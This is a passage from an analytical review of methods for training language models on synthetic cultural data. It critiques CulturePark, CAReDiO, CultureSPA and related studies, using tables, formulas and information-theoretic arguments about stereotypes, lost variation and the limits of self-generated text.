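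Even so, the result doesn't show that GPT-3.5's account of Arab culture is more accurate than people's posts. The two datasets differ in size, subject and format, and CulturePark's data also contains hundreds of survey answers, which CultureBank lacks. Training a model to take positions may prepare it better for a labelling test than training it on descriptions of customs, even if the descriptions are correct.

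### Does the conversation itself help?

For comparison, Li and colleagues generated reasons without any dialogue. They gave GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 the survey question and its answer, and asked for ten reasons to support the answer. On the Chinese, Korean and Turkish tests, CulturePark's models did best, followed by models trained on GPT-4's lists and then models trained on GPT-3.5's.

This comparison is useful because both methods start from a survey answer and aim for about ten reasons, but they differ in more than the use of conversation. The prompt for direct generation, as printed, doesn't name a culture, so the model could list reasons that anyone might give. CulturePark also doesn't mention applying the refinement step to these lists, which raised the Chinese score from .636 to .692 when applied to the dialogues. A fairer test would name the culture, ask for ten reasons and filter both sets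 in the same way.

Li and colleagues also varied the speakers. In Arabic, they compared a man and a woman from the same culture, an Arab and an American of the same sex, and an Arab and an American of different sexes. Starting from 50 seeds, they trained models on 500, 750 and 1,000 examples of each kind. The pairs that differed in both culture and sex gave the best results. On their conference poster, they conclude that data generation needs more diversity.

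A sample dialogue between two Chinese speakers, Wei and Lili, shows why a contrast might help. Both agree that making their parents proud is important, then mostly repeat each other's points about respect, gratitude and success at school. When Lily disagrees with Abdul, the model at least has something new to respond to.

GPT-3.5 plays both Lily and Abdul, so the two roles share the same pretraining, whereas two people from different countries can tell each other things that only one of them knew. The conversation can bring out knowledge that a single prompt would miss, but it can't supply facts that the model lacks. CulturePark notes that a different model could play each role, but even two different models may share many gaps if they learned from similar text.

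CulturePark scored higher than CultureLLM on diversity gain, a measure of variety, but this doesn't show that the reasons in its conversations are true. CultureLLM deliberately keeps the meaning of each question the same, so almost any new reason should score higher, whether true or invented.

The disagreement between the roles can also fade. In the published example of free chat, GPT-3.5 writes the part of Lily, who is supposed to provide the contrast. She starts by stressing individualism and personal achievement, but by the end she completely agrees with Abdul about making parents proud and praises the values their cultures share.

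Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024), in *Persona Inconstancy in Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration*, studied this tendency in the same model. They had GPT-3.5-Turbo play groups of five people from different countries discussing questions about international relations. They asked each persona for its opinion in private before the discussion, excluded personas whose answers didn't fit survey results from their country, and asked the rest again afterwards.

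Baltaji and colleagues found that the groups' decisions reflected more diverse perspectives, which supports the case for conversation. But when one persona disagreed with the other four, it changed its answer after the debate in 46% of cases, and 88% of those new answers matched the group's. Some of this was instability, since 15% of personas changed their answers even when all five had agreed at the start. The persona who spoke first also sometimes changed its opinion after learning who the other participants were, before any of them had spoken.

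CulturePark guards against changes in Abdul's attitude by fixing it in the prompt and having GPT-4 look for contradictions afterwards. Neither safeguard applies to his reasons, which can shift towards whatever Lily has just said as long as they still support the survey answer.

They can also drift towards what other delegates say. In another dialogue about parental pride, Abdul explains that his culture values "filial piety", a term that usually refers to a Confucian ideal. Wei, the Chinese delegate, gives the same explanation and correctly calls it Confucian. Respect for parents matters in both cultures, but a model trained on these lines learns little about how the cultures differ.

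Yao, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *CAReDiO*, make a related criticism of existing cultural datasets, including CulturePark. They argue that such data often misses what is central to a culture and what separates it from similar ones. Two of the researchers had also worked on CulturePark. Their own method shows the generator how it answered for other cultures and asks for something more distinctive. It then scores each answer y to a question x partly by

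log p(c | x, y) − log p(c | x),

which measures how much more likely a model thinks culture c is after reading the answer. Yao and colleagues report better results than earlier datasets with as few as 200 examples, which suggests that much of a dataset like CulturePark's may be redundant. But because a language model estimates these probabilities, a familiar stereotype could score very well.

*Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate* (2026) also uses role-played conversation, but describes its characters in more detail than CulturePark does. The "Western" speaker is a 29-year-old urban planner in Amsterdam who cycles to work, and the "East Asian" speaker is a 22-year-old student from Guangzhou. Each speaker sees the others' answers, refines its own and summarises what the cultures have in common. These biographies may produce livelier answers than a label alone, but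 they give the model no evidence about what people in Amsterdam or Guangzhou think.

### The Hofstede test

Li and colleagues also tested their models with the VSM 2013, the questionnaire based on Hofstede's work. They computed how far each model's scores lay from the published ones for the culture:

distance = √Σ(d_model − d_Hofstede)²,

where the sum runs over the six dimensions and a smaller distance is better. Their models came closer than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by a large margin.

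None of the seeds came from the VSM 2013, so this test is more independent of the training data than a reworded WVS question would be. It also addresses values directly, unlike the tests on spam and insults. However, Gerlach and Eriksson found that people's current answers fit Hofstede's published scores poorly, so a smaller distance from those scores doesn't necessarily mean a better match with people today.

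The printed instruction calls the model "a culture chatbot" without naming a culture, which could affect the result. The word "culture" may be a placeholder for a name such as "Arabic", which the moderation tests used. If it isn't, GPT-4 had no information about which culture to answer for, while the fine-tuned models had each been trained for one.

The formula for each dimension also includes a constant, C. Li and colleagues chose its values to align the answers with Hofstede's older data, but they don't explain how. Different values would change every distance and might change the size of the lead.

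### The teaching study

In the last experiment, 24 people aged 22 to 25 each tried to learn about one of six cultures by talking to a model. For each culture, two people used the CulturePark model and two used GPT-4, which the researchers had told to act like a person from that culture. The participants then took the VSM 2013 as an exam, and the researchers measured how far their answers were from Hofstede's scores.

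| Culture | Distance after learning with GPT-4 | Distance after learning with CulturePark |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 89.89 | 69.57 |
| Bengali | 339.84 | 304.54 |
| German | 224.68 | 173.12 |
| Korean | 222.39 | 183.62 |
| Spanish | 143.33 | 102.53 |
| Turkish | 273.43 | 221.12 |
| Average | 215.59 | 175.75 |

The paper's text lists Portuguese as the sixth culture, but the results table lists Turkish. The averages are correct for the six cultures in the table.

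CulturePark did better in all six comparisons. If the two kinds of model were equally good teachers, one or the other would do better in all six in only about 3% of such studies. This is some evidence of a real difference if the two groups of participants were otherwise alike. Li and colleagues don't report what the participants knew beforehand, and with only two people per model in each culture, one well-informed person could decide a comparison.

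The size of the difference is even less certain. The VSM 2013 formulas multiply differences between mean answers by 25 to 40. If one of two participants changes their answer to question 7 by one step, the pair's power distance score changes by 17.5 points. CulturePark's average advantage over GPT-4 was about 40 points, spread over six dimensions.

Some of the distances are also implausibly large. If all six dimensions ran from 0 to 100, the greatest possible distance between two countries would be about 245. Both Bengali results and one Turkish result exceed this, so some of the participants' scores must have fallen outside the usual range.

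A more basic problem is that the discussion questions resembled the test questions. Li and colleagues say that participants had never seen the VSM 2013, but they gave everyone an outline of ten questions to discuss with the model. These covered whether a good manager needs a precise answer to every question from a subordinate, having two bosses, disagreeing with one's boss and breaking company rules. The VSM 2013 covers all of these subjects, often in similar words. Participants could therefore do well by remembering the model's answers, so the study largely repeats the Hofstede test with people relaying those answers.

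The participants' comments suggest why GPT-4 did worse. Many found its replies vague, and Li and colleagues observed that it stayed neutral even when told to play a person from the culture. A participant who has heard only neutral remarks has no definite opinion to repeat in the exam and has to guess. The CulturePark models gave straightforward opinions, and participants rated the experience of using them 4.33 out of 5 on average, compared with 3 for GPT-4.

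## What do models get wrong when they speak for a culture?

CulturePark takes each delegate's attitude from a survey and leaves the reasons to GPT-3.5. What a generator writes about a group in this way can go wrong in four ways:

- It can be false, like the opinion on working mothers that GPT-3.5 gave Abdul when it had no survey answer to follow.
- It can be true but stereotyped, repeating what outsiders already associate with the group, such as fjords for Norway.
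- It can leave topics out. A dataset on family life that never mentions divorce might not contain a single false sentence.
- It can lose the variation within the group, so that a thousand answers resemble each other far more than the answers of a thousand people would.

Someone who knows the culture can often catch a false statement by reading it. But missing topics, lost variation and, for the most part, stereotypes are properties of a whole dataset, so a filter that checks one example at a time, like CulturePark's, will mostly miss them.

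### False statements

In *LLMs as Cultural Archives*, Tonga, Liu and colleagues (2026) had people from five countries check what GPT-4o, a model from 2024, wrote about everyday life there. The prompts covered 65 subjects, such as wedding food, greetings and inheritance. GPT-4o wrote statements linking two actions, for instance that someone who does one thing will then want to do another, and extended them into longer chains. It wrote in English for all five countries, and also in the national language for the four other than England.

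Each country had two raters, native speakers who had lived there for at least ten years. They judged between 220 and 451 statements per version. The table shows the percentage of positive judgments.

| Country and language | Correct | Specific to the country | Chain is coherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| England, English | 96.6 | 40.0 | 82.9 |
| China, English | 86.9 | 80.8 | 70.2 |
| China, Chinese | 85.2 | 59.1 | 59.9 |
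| Egypt, English | 89.2 | 56.9 | 96.1 |
| Egypt, Arabic | 82.8 | 13.4 | 89.9 |
| Japan, English | 88.3 | 72.7 | 42.9 |
| Japan, Japanese | 83.4 | 55.9 | 63.9 |
| Indonesia, English | 81.0 | 40.0 | 72.2 |
| Indonesia, Indonesian | 70.7 | 42.1 | 73.9 |

Outside England, the raters rejected between 11% and 29% of the statements. That is a high error rate for training data, and the standard was lenient. A statement counted as correct if both actions and the link between them made sense, so "people who buy groceries will want to cook" would pass in any country. Many of the statements probably passed because they were generic. In the Arabic version, 83% of the statements were correct but only 13% were specific to Egypt.

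### Stereotypes and caricature

Tonga and colleagues also had two native speakers look for stereotypes and unfair generalisations in 30 statements about weddings and death, for each language version in four countries. The raters flagged none of the statements about China and 20% of the Japanese-language statements about Japan, with the other versions in between. These rates are fairly low, but the samples are small, and a stereotype can be hard to see in a single statement. For example, a dataset in which every Japanese bride wears a kimono would be misleading, even if each sentence were fine on its own.

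An early attempt to measure this came from Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*. They define a caricature by two features. It individuates, meaning that a reader can tell the text apart from what the model writes for an unspecified person. It also exaggerates, meaning that the text is more about the group than about the topic. To measure exaggeration, they construct an axis running from words typical of the topic to words typical of the group, and compute

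(s − s_topic) / (s_group − s_topic),

where s is the text's similarity to the group end of the axis. The value s_topic comes from texts on the same topic by an unspecified person, and s_group from texts by a member of the group with no topic given. A score near 0 means the text keeps to the topic, and a score near 1 means that the topic has made almost no difference.

Cheng and colleagues had GPT-4 write forum comments and interview answers as 15 kinds of people. In one example, the nonbinary persona was given the topic of computers and electronics but wrote about identity and activism. Among the forum comments, exaggeration was highest for nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas. Broad topics such as health led to more exaggeration than specific ones.

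This supports using survey questions as seeds, because they are about something specific. The interview answers to real survey questions scored about as low as the forum comments on specific topics. CulturePark's open-ended follow-up about the delegate's culture looks riskier. A low score doesn't rule out stereotypes, though. GPT-4's comments as a woman scored low, but they included one praising a new vacuum cleaner.

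Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, suggest that a prompt naming a group may bring out what others think of its members rather than what the members think themselves. This is because online text rarely records who wrote it, and when a passage does name a group, the writer may well be an outsider.

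To test this, the researchers collected answers from 3,200 people in the United States, covering 16 identities. Some people answered as themselves, and others imitated a member of a group they didn't belong to. The researchers used six measures of similarity to compare both sets of answers with those of four models from 2023, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When asked what it is like to be a person with impaired vision, the models gave answers significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations than to the members' own answers in 18 of 24 comparisons. The same was true in 23 comparisons for white people and 16 for nonbinary people. When GPT-4 was asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned not being able to see the crowds at the border.

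The pattern was less consistent for other identities, and it didn't appear when models judged whether a message was offensive. Replacing the label "Black man" with a typical name such as Darnell Pierre often brought the answers closer to those of Black participants. CulturePark gives its delegates names, which might help a little, but its prompt also includes the label.

These are American social groups, so the result may not apply to national cultures. The models are also old, though CulturePark used one of them, GPT-3.5.

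### Missing topics

For *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) asked gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to write 50 stories for each of 236 countries and territories. The prompt specified only length and nationality. They counted words across all 11,800 stories, read the Norwegian, American, Palestinian and Israeli ones closely, and sampled many of the others.

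Rettberg and Wigers found the same plot in the stories for nearly every country. Someone lives in or returns to a small town or village where people have lost touch with their traditions, and brings the community back together, often by organising a festival. In a story for Ghana, young people absorbed in their smartphones relearn the traditional dances. In the Norwegian stories, girls meet forest spirits who warn that the village is under threat. The scenery differs between countries, but after about ten stories for any one of them, Rettberg and Wigers found nothing new.

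The stories contain almost no romance and tone down real conflicts. The Palestinian stories involve a conflict, but the characters mostly respond by standing firm with their community. These scenes nearly always take place near an olive tree. Rettberg and Wigers point out that OpenAI trains its models to avoid subjects such as extremism, harassment and sexual exploitation, which are central to many novels and films.

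The study had no matching set of stories by people, so it can't show exactly how much is missing. It used a bare prompt to expose the model's defaults, and it notes that writers who work with a model get more interesting results. But the defaults matter for synthetic data, because a developer who needs thousands of examples will usually run a few fixed prompts over and over.

In *Can LLMs Cook Jamaican Couscous?*, Carichon, Rampa and Farnadi (2026) compared recipes written by language models with recipes written by people. They used a collection of 500 dishes with versions by people from 130 countries. They had eight open models write 44 recipes for each combination of dish and country, varying the wording of the prompt. They then measured how much the words in each version differed from those in the original recipes.

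When people adapt a dish for another country, they tend to change it more if the two countries are further apart in values, language, religion or geography. The models mostly failed to reproduce this pattern. On the two measures where the link was strongest for people, it was negligible or reversed for the models. The models changed a dish a great deal even when the prompt asked for a version from its own country, and asking for something traditional rather than creative made little difference.

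The models' recipes also left out many ingredients that people kept, especially in East Asian and South American dishes. They relied heavily on onion, garlic, salt and other ingredients found in kitchens everywhere. Even when the prompt named a country, between 15% and 40% of the models' titles named the wrong one, typically Morocco instead of Tunisia or China instead of Taiwan.

The study's set-up may explain some of this. Two of the eight models often produced fragments, and none of the eight was a leading commercial system. Carichon and colleagues also applied a strong penalty to repeated words, which would push a model towards unusual ingredients. If the penalty also covered words in the prompt, it would have discouraged the models from repeating the right country's name.

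### Lost variation

Wang and colleagues found that all four of their models gave less varied answers than people did, for nearly every group and on nearly every measure. When they sorted the answers to each question into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 typically fell into only three. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, didn't solve the problem, because GPT-4 began to produce nonsense before the opinions in its answers became as varied as people's.

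They blame the training objective, which rewards a model for predicting likely text. This can't be the whole explanation, because a model that met the objective perfectly would reproduce rare opinions as often as they occur in its training text. Later training to give helpful, inoffensive answers probably contributes too, as Wang and colleagues suggest for the GPT models.

Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, compared the answers of seven models with those of 1,000 World Values Survey respondents on 55 questions, five from each of eleven subject areas. The models answered first without any information about the respondent, and then with a profile listing the person's age, education, occupation, continent, social class and immigration status.

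Their main measure is the share of respondents whom the model pulls towards the centre of their group. Suppose there are only three questions, and the median answers in a group are 3, 2 and 4. One member answered 5, 2 and 1, which is

√(2² + 0² + 3²) ≈ 3.6

from the centre. Given this person's profile, the model answers 3, 3 and 4, which is only 1 from the centre, so this respondent counts as pulled. Another member answered 3, 2 and 3, at a distance of 1. For that person the model answers 4, 2 and 2, at a distance of about 2.2, so this respondent doesn't count. If the answers came from another real member of the group instead of a model, they would be closer to the centre about half the time. The human baseline is therefore 50%.

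In the table below, accuracy is the average correlation between a model's 55 answers and the respondent's own. The last column shows results from a test in which the models learned about the respondent from a conversation.

| Model | Accuracy, no profile | Accuracy, profile | Pulled to centre, profile | Pulled to centre, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.510 | 0.494 | 28.0% | 19.5% |
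| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.336 | 0.605 | 55.3% | 43.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 0.400 | 0.614 | 66.9% | 52.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.599 | 0.550 | 69.4% | 46.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.547 | 0.606 | 79.8% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.584 | 0.613 | 80.8% | 32.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.558 | 0.617 | 83.2% | 71.7% |

The profile improved accuracy for five of the seven models, and all five pulled more than half of the respondents towards the centre. Llama-3.1-8B pulled only 28% towards the centre, but it was the least accurate model when given a profile, and its answers were often further from the centre than the respondent's own.

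Zhong and colleagues then shuffled the group labels 10,000 times to see whether the groups mattered. If a model gave middling answers for every group, the real labels would not produce a higher rate than shuffled ones. For the five models that gained accuracy, the real labels produced a significantly higher rate on all six attributes. This shows that the models respond to the groups, but not how much of the 80% is due to them.

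Part of the result has an innocent explanation. When only a stranger's age, job and continent are known, the best guess about their opinions is whatever is typical of such people, so a model that guesses well will score high on this measure. But good guesses about a thousand people make poor training data, because they all fall close to the centre and so don't represent the people in the population with unusual opinions.

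Good guessing also doesn't explain why five of the seven models exaggerated the differences between groups, Qwen2.5-72B by 46% and QwQ-32B by 77%. For every model except QwQ-32B, answers within a group varied only 49% to 75% as much as people's did. Most of the models thus made members of a group too similar to one another, and several made the groups too different, much as stereotypes do. The groups are broad, and the only geographical ones are continents, so the study doesn't show how models represent Jordanians or Koreans.

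In the conversation test, GPT-5 played each respondent and asked a chatbot for career or investment advice while mentioning the same personal details. The average share of respondents pulled to the centre fell from 66.2% to 43.8%. Zhong and colleagues think that a compact profile triggers a group prototype and that individual detail weakens it. For GPT-5.1, career conversations of up to three turns made no difference, and the share fell only with all five turns.

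This is weaker evidence of better portrayals than it may seem. GPT-5 invented the individual details, so they held no information about the respondent's real values. Compared with the profile, five of the seven models became less accurate, and six gave answers that were even more alike within a group. The conversations apparently moved the answers away from the group's centre without restoring the variety. Zhong and colleagues also used 80 real chatbot conversations, and the answers again moved clearly away from the centre for three of the four models tested, but they didn't measure whether the answers moved closer to the user.

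In a small further experiment with GPT-5.1, Zhong and colleagues expanded the profile with statements based on the respondent's own survey answers, for example that the person strongly values family. The share pulled to the centre rose from 81.4% to 93.3%. CulturePark's prompts also combine a group label with a survey answer, so they may have a similar effect.

### Does writing in the local language help?

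Tonga and colleagues expected GPT-4o to describe a culture best in its own language, but their raters mostly preferred the English versions. Indonesian was a partial exception, since its statements were slightly more specific to the country and formed slightly more coherent chains.

A model may know more in the local language and still write it worse. Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, tried to separate the two with multiple-choice questions in 13 languages and about 80 models. Some questions concerned the local culture and others required no local knowledge. For each kind, they estimated a model's ability in the local language and in English on a scale that allows for the difficulty of the questions. They then calculated

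knowledge gap = (local − English, cultural questions) − (local − English, general questions).

The second bracket measures general skill in the language. For Telugu and Nepali, the average knowledge gap is −0.27 − (−1.22) = 0.95. The models did worse in these languages even on local questions, but by much less than their weak grasp of the languages would suggest. The knowledge gap favoured the local language in 98% of model-language combinations.

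The design probably exaggerates this advantage. The cultural questions came from local sources and were translated into English, whereas the general ones came from a test first written in English. Each set may be easier in its original language, and both effects would widen the gap. On the cultural questions alone, the strongest models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6) did better in the local language than in English in most cases, although this comparison also relies on translated English versions.

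Choosing the right answer is also easier than writing a good one, so this doesn't contradict the raters' preference for GPT-4o's English. Tonga and colleagues also added the extracted statements to smaller models' prompts. On a test of Arab culture, the Arabic statements raised average accuracy by 0.4 points and the English ones lowered it by 0.7, though the raters had found the Arabic ones much less specific to Egypt. These differences are small, but a developer with a recent generator has good reason to try both languages.

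### What models get right

Models also reproduce many real differences between countries. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023; later extended to GPT-4o) compared five OpenAI models with survey results from 107 countries and territories. It used ten questions that place a country on two dimensions, from traditional to secular values and from an emphasis on security to an emphasis on self-expression.

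When the prompt named no country, all five models gave answers closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o's answers were 4.10 units from Jordan's, but the distance fell to 0.36 when the prompt told it to answer as an average person born and living in Jordan. Across all countries, naming the country cut GPT-4o's average distance from 2.42 to 1.57 and brought its answers closer for 71% of countries.

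Naming the country helped the later models more. It reduced the average distance by 0.28 for GPT-3 and 0.52 for GPT-3.5, but by 0.85 to 1.04 for GPT-4, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o. A current model would probably make fewer mistakes about the average Jordanian than GPT-3.5 did.

Naming the country in the prompt made the answers less accurate for some countries. GPT-4o's position was only 0.20 from Finland's before the prompt mentioned Finland and 2.43 away afterwards, so its portrayal of Finns was evidently less accurate than its default answers. The test compares only one average position per country, so it can't detect a loss of variation within a country.

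## Can a model learn about a culture from text it wrote itself?

CultureLLM takes every answer in its training data from a survey. Some later methods use no survey answers and have a language model write all the cultural content, sometimes to train that same model. It is hard to see how a model could learn about a culture from its own text, which would seem to contain nothing the model lacks. Information theory makes this objection precise.

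### The argument that it cannot

Let C be the facts about a culture, G the generator and T the text it writes. The mutual information I(C; G) measures, in bits, how much someone who could inspect the generator would learn about the culture. If the text depends on the culture only through the generator, we have a chain C → G → T, and the data processing inequality applies:

I(C; T) ≤ I(C; G).

Text made only from a generator contains no more information about a culture than the generator does. Sampling more text or having the generator revise its drafts doesn't change this, because both steps only process what is already in the generator. If a developer fine-tunes the generator on its own text, the new model also can't contain more information about the culture than the original did, because it comes entirely from the original and that text.

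Survey answers raise the limit by the amount of information they contain. An answer with four options holds at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits. CultureLLM uses 50 answers for each culture, and if each had four options, they would hold at most

50 × 2 = 100 bits.

The training text could then hold at most I(C; G) + 100 bits about the culture. That 100 bits is about the size of a dozen letters of plain text. The limit stays the same whether GPT-4 writes ten paraphrases of each question or ten thousand, because they all repeat the same 50 answers. The survey adds less where the generator could have guessed the result. If the generator already gives the survey's answer a probability of 90%, learning that answer adds only log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.15 bits.

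A few bits of outside information can still have a large effect on a model if they determine which part of its existing knowledge it uses. Picking one country out of 200 takes fewer than 8 bits, yet in tests by Tao and colleagues, adding the word "Jordan" to a prompt moved GPT-4o's answers most of the way to those of Jordanians.

Bits don't measure accuracy either. On yes-or-no questions, a generator that was always wrong would hold as much information as one that was always right, because reversing its answers would give the truth. But a developer would need evidence from outside the generator to know to reverse them.

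### How such training can still help

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) points out that the inequality appears to make synthetic data worthless, although such data does improve models. Mathematicians also derive new knowledge from axioms without new observations, and the program AlphaZero learned sophisticated strategies by playing against itself. The paper proposes accounting for limits on computation, because a theorem may follow from the axioms but nobody can use it until someone has worked it out.

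*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) expresses a similar idea with a quantity called accessible information, which is the most that any procedure within a given computing budget can extract. For a budget b and a larger budget b + 1,

I_b ≤ I_(b+1) ≤ I_total.

More processing can raise the accessible amount but never the total.

For cultural data, this means that training can make a model use what it already holds. This is called elicitation. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) defines a gap that shows how much room there is for it:

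gap = P(correct answer | English question, country named) − P(correct answer | translated question, no country named).

If the gap is positive, the model is more likely to give the right answer for a country when the prompt names that country. Training that closed the gap would be useful even if it taught the model no new facts.

A model can derive a theorem from axioms, but it can't work out by reasoning alone what share of Jordanians want to make their parents proud. AlphaZero could also use the rules of the game to determine who had won, while a model writing about Jordan has no such rules to check its answers against.

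A second reply is that one model may write the data and a different model may be trained on it. If the first model is stronger, this training can give the weaker model knowledge it lacked, which is called distillation. The trained model can end up with at most the knowledge that the two models had between them.

Selecting drafts with an outside check can also add information. A Jordanian reader who picks the best of four drafts adds up to 2 bits with each choice, and one who only accepts or rejects a draft adds up to 1 bit. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) argues that synthetic data can be effective only if the process includes something outside the model that is correlated with the facts, such as a verifier. This requirement seems too strict if data counts as effective when it helps a model make better use of what it already knows.

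When the same model writes the text and is trained on it, and nobody outside checks the text, only elicitation applies. We would then expect large gains over a model that hasn't been told which country it is answering for, smaller gains over the same model with a good prompt, and little improvement on questions of fact.

### Keeping the answers that change

Xu, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models*, tested elicitation in a nearly pure form. Their method, CultureSPA, trains a small model on its own answers. They used the open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct and followed four steps:

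1. The model writes 13,000 multiple-choice questions in the style of 260 questions from the World Values Survey. A filter removes 153 of them.
2. The model answers each remaining question 19 times, once with no country named and once as a person from each of 18 countries.
3. For each country, a program keeps only the answers that differ from the answer with no country named.
4. The researchers fine-tune the model on the questions and answers that remain.

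About 27% of the answers changed when the prompt named a country, which left 62,127 training examples. The questions were modeled on the survey's, but none of the answers came from it.

In a variant, the prompt also tells the model to think about how the country relates to other cultures. Xu and colleagues tried this instruction both when generating data and when testing. They scored how close the models' answers came to each country's most common survey answers, with 100 as a perfect score.

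| Prompt during the test | Untrained model | CultureSPA | CultureSPA, comparison data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No country named | 62.29 | – | – |
| Country named | 66.22 | 67.29 | 68.01 |
| Country named, with comparison | 67.50 | 67.77 | 67.65 |
| Country named, with five survey answers | 67.33 | 68.45 | 68.26 |
| Comparison and five survey answers | 67.66 | 69.11 | 68.96 |

Naming the country in the prompt raised the untrained model's score by nearly four points, and training with CultureSPA added one or two more. With the comparison prompt, the untrained model scored 67.50, about as well as the trained one, and training then added at most 0.27 points. We would expect this if training and prompting draw on the same knowledge. But training added more than a point when the prompt also contained real survey answers to similar questions, so the two don't overlap completely. Mistral-7B, another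 small open model, gained about four points from training.

Xu and colleagues also tried other ways of selecting the same amount of data. Training only on answers that had not changed helped with a few countries, such as Canada and the Netherlands, but hurt the results for Asia and Africa. Random selection gave better results across cultures than this, and training on the changed answers gave the best results. Practice with survey questions can't explain the difference, because all three training sets provided it.

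The rationale for CultureSPA's selection rule is that answers that adapt readily to a country are more likely to be accurate, while answers that stay the same often reflect bias. But the rule keeps any answer that differs from the model's default, without checking whether it is accurate. This is useful when the default is wrong for the country. When Tao and colleagues named Finland in the prompt, however, GPT-4o's answers moved away from those of real Finns. CultureSPA's rule would keep mistakes of this kind and discard correct answers that had stayed the same. With the ordinary prompt, CultureSPA's scores rose for 14 of the 18 countries and fell for Germany, China, Ethiopia and New Zealand.

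The survey questions had little effect on the score. When Xu and colleagues used one example question per topic instead of all 260, the score was 67.28, almost exactly the same as before.

### Learning from a larger model's role-play

*Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models* (Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych, 2025) draws on research into how people acquire a culture, partly by imitating others and understanding their intentions. Its method, CLCA, therefore trains models on everyday encounters instead of opinions. The encounters were generated by a larger model than the ones being trained, so distillation could contribute to the results.

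GPT-4 first adapts social scenarios to a country, for instance by moving a conversation from a bar in London to a teahouse in Suzhou. Llama-3.1-70B then plays both people, each with a private goal. Its instructions include short descriptions based on Hofstede's dimensions and a map of cultural values, such as "highly hierarchical" for China. GPT-4 filters the conversations, and a model labels the intention behind each turn, sometimes with a cultural explanation. The smaller models learn to continue the conversations and to state the intentions.

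In one example, a security guard at a Chinese shopping mall offers to escort a tourist to the restroom. The label attributes the offer to the respect customarily shown to older people in Chinese culture, though the guard is 35 and the tourist is 45. A guard almost anywhere might have made the same offer, so the generator has presented ordinary helpfulness as a Chinese norm.

The filtered data contains just 509 conversations from China, Germany, the United Kingdom, Mexico and Japan. To test the models, Liu and colleagues gave them the profiles of 1,000 survey respondents per country and asked 44 questions about social values. They measured how often a model matched the individual respondent, and how far its spread of answers P was from the survey's spread Q:

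D = average over questions of Σ P(k) log[P(k) / Q(k)],

where k runs over the possible answers and 0 is a perfect match.

| Model | Distance before | Distance after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.601 | 0.511 | 31.6% | 39.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.632 | 0.608 | 29.8% | 31.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.608 | 0.593 | 32.8% | 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.482 | 0.488 | 44.1% | 43.4% |
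| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.596 | 0.552 | 32.1% | 36.5% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.575 | 0.532 | 32.7% | 37.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.608 | 0.603 | 32.7% | 33.7% |

Six of the seven models improved. The exception, Qwen2.5-7B, had the best scores before training. Even the most improved model, Llama-3.1-8B, scored lower after training than the untrained Qwen2.5-7B.

Accuracy depended on which model generated the conversations. Llama-3.1-8B reached only 34.9% with conversations from Qwen2.5-32B. Liu and colleagues attribute this to lower-quality text, some of which mixed languages, and to fewer conversations passing the filter. Accuracy was also lower without GPT-4's filtering, at 36.1%. GPT-4 can contribute its own knowledge as a judge, but its judgments don't come from people in the five countries.

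It is less clear that cultural facts passed from the generator to the trained model. Liu and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B on factual conversations based on Wikipedia pages about the five cultures, and on role-played conversations about topics such as food and holidays. Neither improved its survey answers. Mathematics conversations reduced the distance slightly, to between 0.58 and 0.59. Liu and colleagues conclude that social interaction makes the difference, and the controls support this over the simpler explanation that any role-play would help. The social conversations might convey attitudes that the factual material lacks, or make the model better at answering as the person in the profile.

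A small human check suggests that the gains on the survey don't depend much on whether the cultural explanations are right. Two people from each country judged the labelled intentions in five conversations. They accepted 92% of the cultural intentions for Japan but 61% for Germany, yet Llama-3.1-8B's distance from the survey fell most for Germany. Five conversations per country are too few for firm conclusions, and Liu and colleagues found that raters could give the same material opposite labels. They also warn that the role-played data may contain stereotypes and caricatures.

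### How CAReDiO scores its own text

CAReDiO, the method by Yao and colleagues, can generate text with either the model it will train or a stronger one. They call the first case eliciting latent knowledge and the second distillation. The method searches for text that is both representative, meaning central to a culture, and distinctive, meaning different from what people elsewhere would say.

The generator first writes questions on topics such as family obligations, work and religion, without naming the country. It then answers each question several times while playing different people from the target culture, and uses its answers for other countries as a contrast.

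Simulated raters then score how representative the answers are. The same model plays three researchers from other countries, several cultural experts, and 15 ordinary people with profiles from the World Values Survey. In theory, each rater measures how much an answer raises the probability of the target culture, but with the published prompt, each rater just gives a rating from 1 to 5.

To measure distinctiveness, the generator writes a reference answer for each culture. A program then checks whether the candidate answer is closer to the reference for the target culture than to the others. The total score is

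λ₁ × representativeness + λ₂ × distinctiveness + λ₃ × variety,

where the λs are weights. The best answer survives, the generator rewrites the question to draw out more high-scoring points, and the cycle repeats. Finally, the program removes near-duplicates and selects the best examples for fine-tuning. The survey contributes only the profiles, without any of the respondents' opinions.

### What if the model's picture is wrong?

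The mathematical justification for CAReDiO contains a step that matters a great deal here. Ideally, the method would choose an answer y to question x by

log p_c(y | x) − log p_θ(y | x),

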